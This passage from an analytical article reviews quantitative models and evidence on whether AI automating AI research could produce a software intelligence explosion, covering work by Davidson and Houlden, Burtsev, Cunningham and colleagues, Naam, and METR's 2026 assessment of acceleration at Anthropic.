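| Starting *r* | OOMs of acceleration, ceiling 6 OOM away | Ceiling 11 OOM away | Ceiling 16 OOM away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

Software that starts at *r* = 2 with 6 OOM of room to improve accelerates for longer than software that starts at *r* = 1.2 with 16 OOM. The value from which returns start to fall therefore matters as much as where the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden also use the straight line and acknowledge that it may be too aggressive or too conservative.

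### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model covered more of the economy, including spending on compute and research on both chips and software. In the model, AI takes over research tasks gradually. His median estimate of the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Since he put the gap at 4 OOM of effective compute, this implies average growth of about 1.4 OOM a year. That growth came partly from rising investment and partly from AI's own contribution to research. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but partial automation is still important because AI that can do half of a researcher's work will find some of the easier improvements before AI that can do all of it arrives.

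### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

Davidson and Houlden start measuring later, when AI fully automates AI research. To make this precise, they imagine replacing every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They assume that compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check what the AI systems are doing.

Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much faster software would improve immediately after automation. Researchers' direct answers in one survey implied a factor of 10, and their answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 28. Davidson and Houlden also use a simple formula in which labour and compute are equally important. In this formula, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^0.3, or 2.8 times, because they duplicate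 some of each other's work. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 15. They chose a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. The median is lower than all three estimates partly because weaker AI will have used up some of the easy gains.

Their estimate of *r* starts from data on image classifiers and goes through five adjustments:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency of image classifiers | 1.4 |
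| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final distribution for *r* is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6. That choice alone gives a 58% chance that *r* exceeds 1 and progress accelerates. The median is also very sensitive to the adjustments. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden double *r* because a more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one. If the right factor is 1.5 instead of 2, and the other adjustments stay the same, the median is about 0.9 and progress slows from the start.

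### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the first fully automated researchers take 10²⁸ FLOP to train and are about as capable as human experts, then human learning is 4 orders of magnitude more efficient. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

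They then ask how much better than human learning software could get:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better-prepared material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3–10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3–30 |
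| Direct communication between copies | 3–10 |

The first factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Multiplying all the factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (OOM). Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 OOM in case some of the gains overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 OOM above the first fully automated researchers.

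This is the weakest part of the estimate, as they acknowledge. Most of the factors are guesses, and the errors in each carry over to their product. The largest historical gain they cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in training a model as good as GPT-2. Their estimate is also about how much capability could improve with a fixed amount of compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability might fall by much less, since no method could train a general AI with only a few operations.

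### Several years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden drew many random combinations of these values and simulated the result. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they credit half of AI progress to software. A year of total progress therefore equals two years of software progress:

| Total progress, at the recent pace | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
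|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The median inputs give about the same result as the simulation. By the paper's measure, software currently doubles every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. With *r* starting at 1.2, *p* at 0.3 and the ceiling at 11 orders of magnitude, software then doubles about 25 times in the first year. That is just over six years of software progress, or three years of total progress, which is the time that passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

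Most of this comes from the initial speed-up, not from the loop getting faster. In the median case, acceleration ends after less than 2 OOM, and the pace never rises much above its starting level. Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. If they mean acceleration, the two sides are closer than they seem, though they would still disagree about the initial speed-up and how much progress follows once acceleration ends.

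The simulation leaves out growth in compute, which would speed up progress, and deliberate pauses, which would slow it down. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it gives some reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios. They conclude that 30 years of progress in one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a wholly new approach to AI.

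### Experiments that need compute

An AI that does research can think of ideas very quickly but has to test them on real chips. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and making the AI more capable can't speed it up any further.

In Davidson and Houlden's formula, extra labour can speed up research without limit. The formula gives labour and compute equal weight, so with compute fixed, 100 times as much effective labour makes research ten times as fast, and 10,000 times as much makes it 100 times as fast. This assumes that extra thinking can always replace some experiments. Extra thinking can replace many, since good researchers choose more informative tests, run them at smaller scale and catch mistakes before wasting a run, but there is probably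 a limit to how many.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, researchers can repeat an earlier experiment with half the compute. This works best when small experiments predict the results of large ones, which is doubtful if efficiency gains depend on scale as heavily as Gundlach and colleagues found.

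### Work that still needs people

Some research tasks, such as choosing which questions to pursue or approving an expensive training run, may be hard to automate. If people still have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast. If they have to do 20%, the limit is five times.

Measures of output can hide this problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled productivity. The productivity gain is much less than eightfold because people write more code when it takes less effort, and the extra code is worth less.

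Software can keep improving after research speed levels off. Once research runs at a constant speed, cumulative input *I* grows by the same amount every month. With *r* at 1.2, each tenfold increase in *I* makes software 16 times as efficient. But each tenfold increase takes longer than the last, so efficiency ends up growing only a little faster than linearly.

### The time to train a successor

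Each new generation of AI must also be trained and tested before it can help build the next one. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden use part of each software gain to make training faster instead of making models better. The probabilities barely change, because in most of their runs progress does not accelerate enough for training time to matter much.

In its analysis of the most explosive cases, Forethought treats progress as a series of separate steps and calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite however much each generation improves on the last. In the example with a constant *r* of 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes 3.4 days. If training and testing need at least two weeks and each generation brings one doubling, the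 doublings stop getting shorter after the seventh, and growth becomes exponential. The growth rate would then keep rising only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts a number on the effect of this delay. Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of new cases that each case causes. In his model it is

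R = usable gain in research productivity / rate at which research gets harder

An extra improvement sets off a series of further improvements, which grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1. If an improvement takes time *τ* to lead to better research, the series cannot grow faster than ln *R*/*τ*, however much money and compute a company adds. For example, if *R* is 1.5 and *τ* is six months, the effects of the extra improvement take at least ten months to double.

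When the delay is zero, Burtsev's *R* plays the same role as *r* in Davidson and Houlden's model. He also considers a finite frontier that makes research harder as AI approaches it. If the usable gain stays constant, *R* then falls in a straight line, as *r* does in the worked example, and self-amplification is temporary. The straight line is an assumption in both models, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

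Burtsev's model also allows several laboratories to amplify each other. For example, two laboratories might each have an *R* of 0.6 on their own and pass on improvements worth another 0.5 to the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they could, because their combined *R* is 1.1. An estimate from a single company can therefore leave out part of the loop.

### How strong the loop has to be

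In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a team that includes Parker Whitfill gives a more general condition. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. For each link in the loop, they use an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself when

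*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the search for further ones, *b* is their effect on AI capability, and *c* is the effect of capability on research. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because better technology leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to an *a* of 0.75 and a *bc* of 0.3, so *a* + *bc* is 1.05. A small drop in *a*, *b* or *c* would bring that total below 1.

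Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual gain at about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that AI progress had not yet reached the threshold, but that the feedback loop was getting stronger. Neither figure is precise, because the 9% depends on what engineers think they gain and the 15% depends on how the model links algorithms to ECI scores.

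AI might become much better at a narrow task, such as tuning its own training code, without becoming equally good at broader work, such as medicine or business. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while most economically useful abilities improve slowly. Even a strong feedback loop in which AI improves its own software would therefore not necessarily produce a fast takeoff across the economy.

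Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In September he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. He thinks better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing.

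Naam's last argument fits the history of chips, where research effort had to grow 18-fold to keep Moore's law going. But the size of his shortfall is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses to chart the loop's strength. Their 9% and 15% differ by less than a factor of two, so Naam must be assuming that AI helps research much less than engineers report, or that ideas become harder to find much faster. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Epoch AI had already found faster growth on three of four capability measures, though a single increase in speed is not runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and asks for better data.

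### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found progress about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where AI usually does best.

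The central figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier results were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

Outsiders cannot tell from released models whether the acceleration is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models that Anthropic has not released. The redacted evidence may not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

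If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have increased researchers' output by much more. Cotra supposes that software and compute each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If experiments are as important as labour, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Labour also has to keep growing because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers work as if they were ten times as fast. Staff informally report a factor of about 12.

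That would also mean the loop has become stronger. If each ECI point raises productivity by 9%, a tenfold gain takes 27 points, compared with 16 points at 15%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that the gain per point has risen recently. But their inference, like Cotra's, depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

### Davidson's reading

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the loop into three links.

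More capable AI now seems to supply much more research labour than Davidson had expected, and this labour seems to produce real progress even though compute growth has not accelerated. He thinks this refutes the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour makes little difference unless compute growth also speeds up. In the half-and-half project described above, research could never become more than twice as fast, and a tripling of software progress already exceeds that limit. Progress could still plausibly hit a bottleneck at higher speeds or depend on ever larger training runs. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, according to Mowshowitz.

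The last link is how much progress a given amount of research produces. Some of the recent acceleration may have come from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that progress has doubled but thinks AI contributed little must conclude that research has become more productive.

METR's figure cannot show whether *r* is above 1. Anthropic's compute and staff were growing during the year, while *r* describes what happens when AI does all the research on fixed hardware. AI can also double the pace once by taking over a large group of tasks, without making each later doubling faster. To measure *r*, researchers would need to follow several generations of models and separate AI's contribution from the effects of growth in everything else.

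A fast takeoff does not require *r* to exceed 1. Suppose that software now doubles every three months, full automation makes it eight times as fast, and *r* is only 0.8. In the simple equation, progress slows from the first doubling, but it takes 12 doublings to return to the old pace. Software therefore becomes about 4,000 times as efficient in 14 months, instead of the three years this would have taken at the old rate. For a loop that never accelerates, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress only two to three times as fast. He thinks that even this would be more than society could handle.
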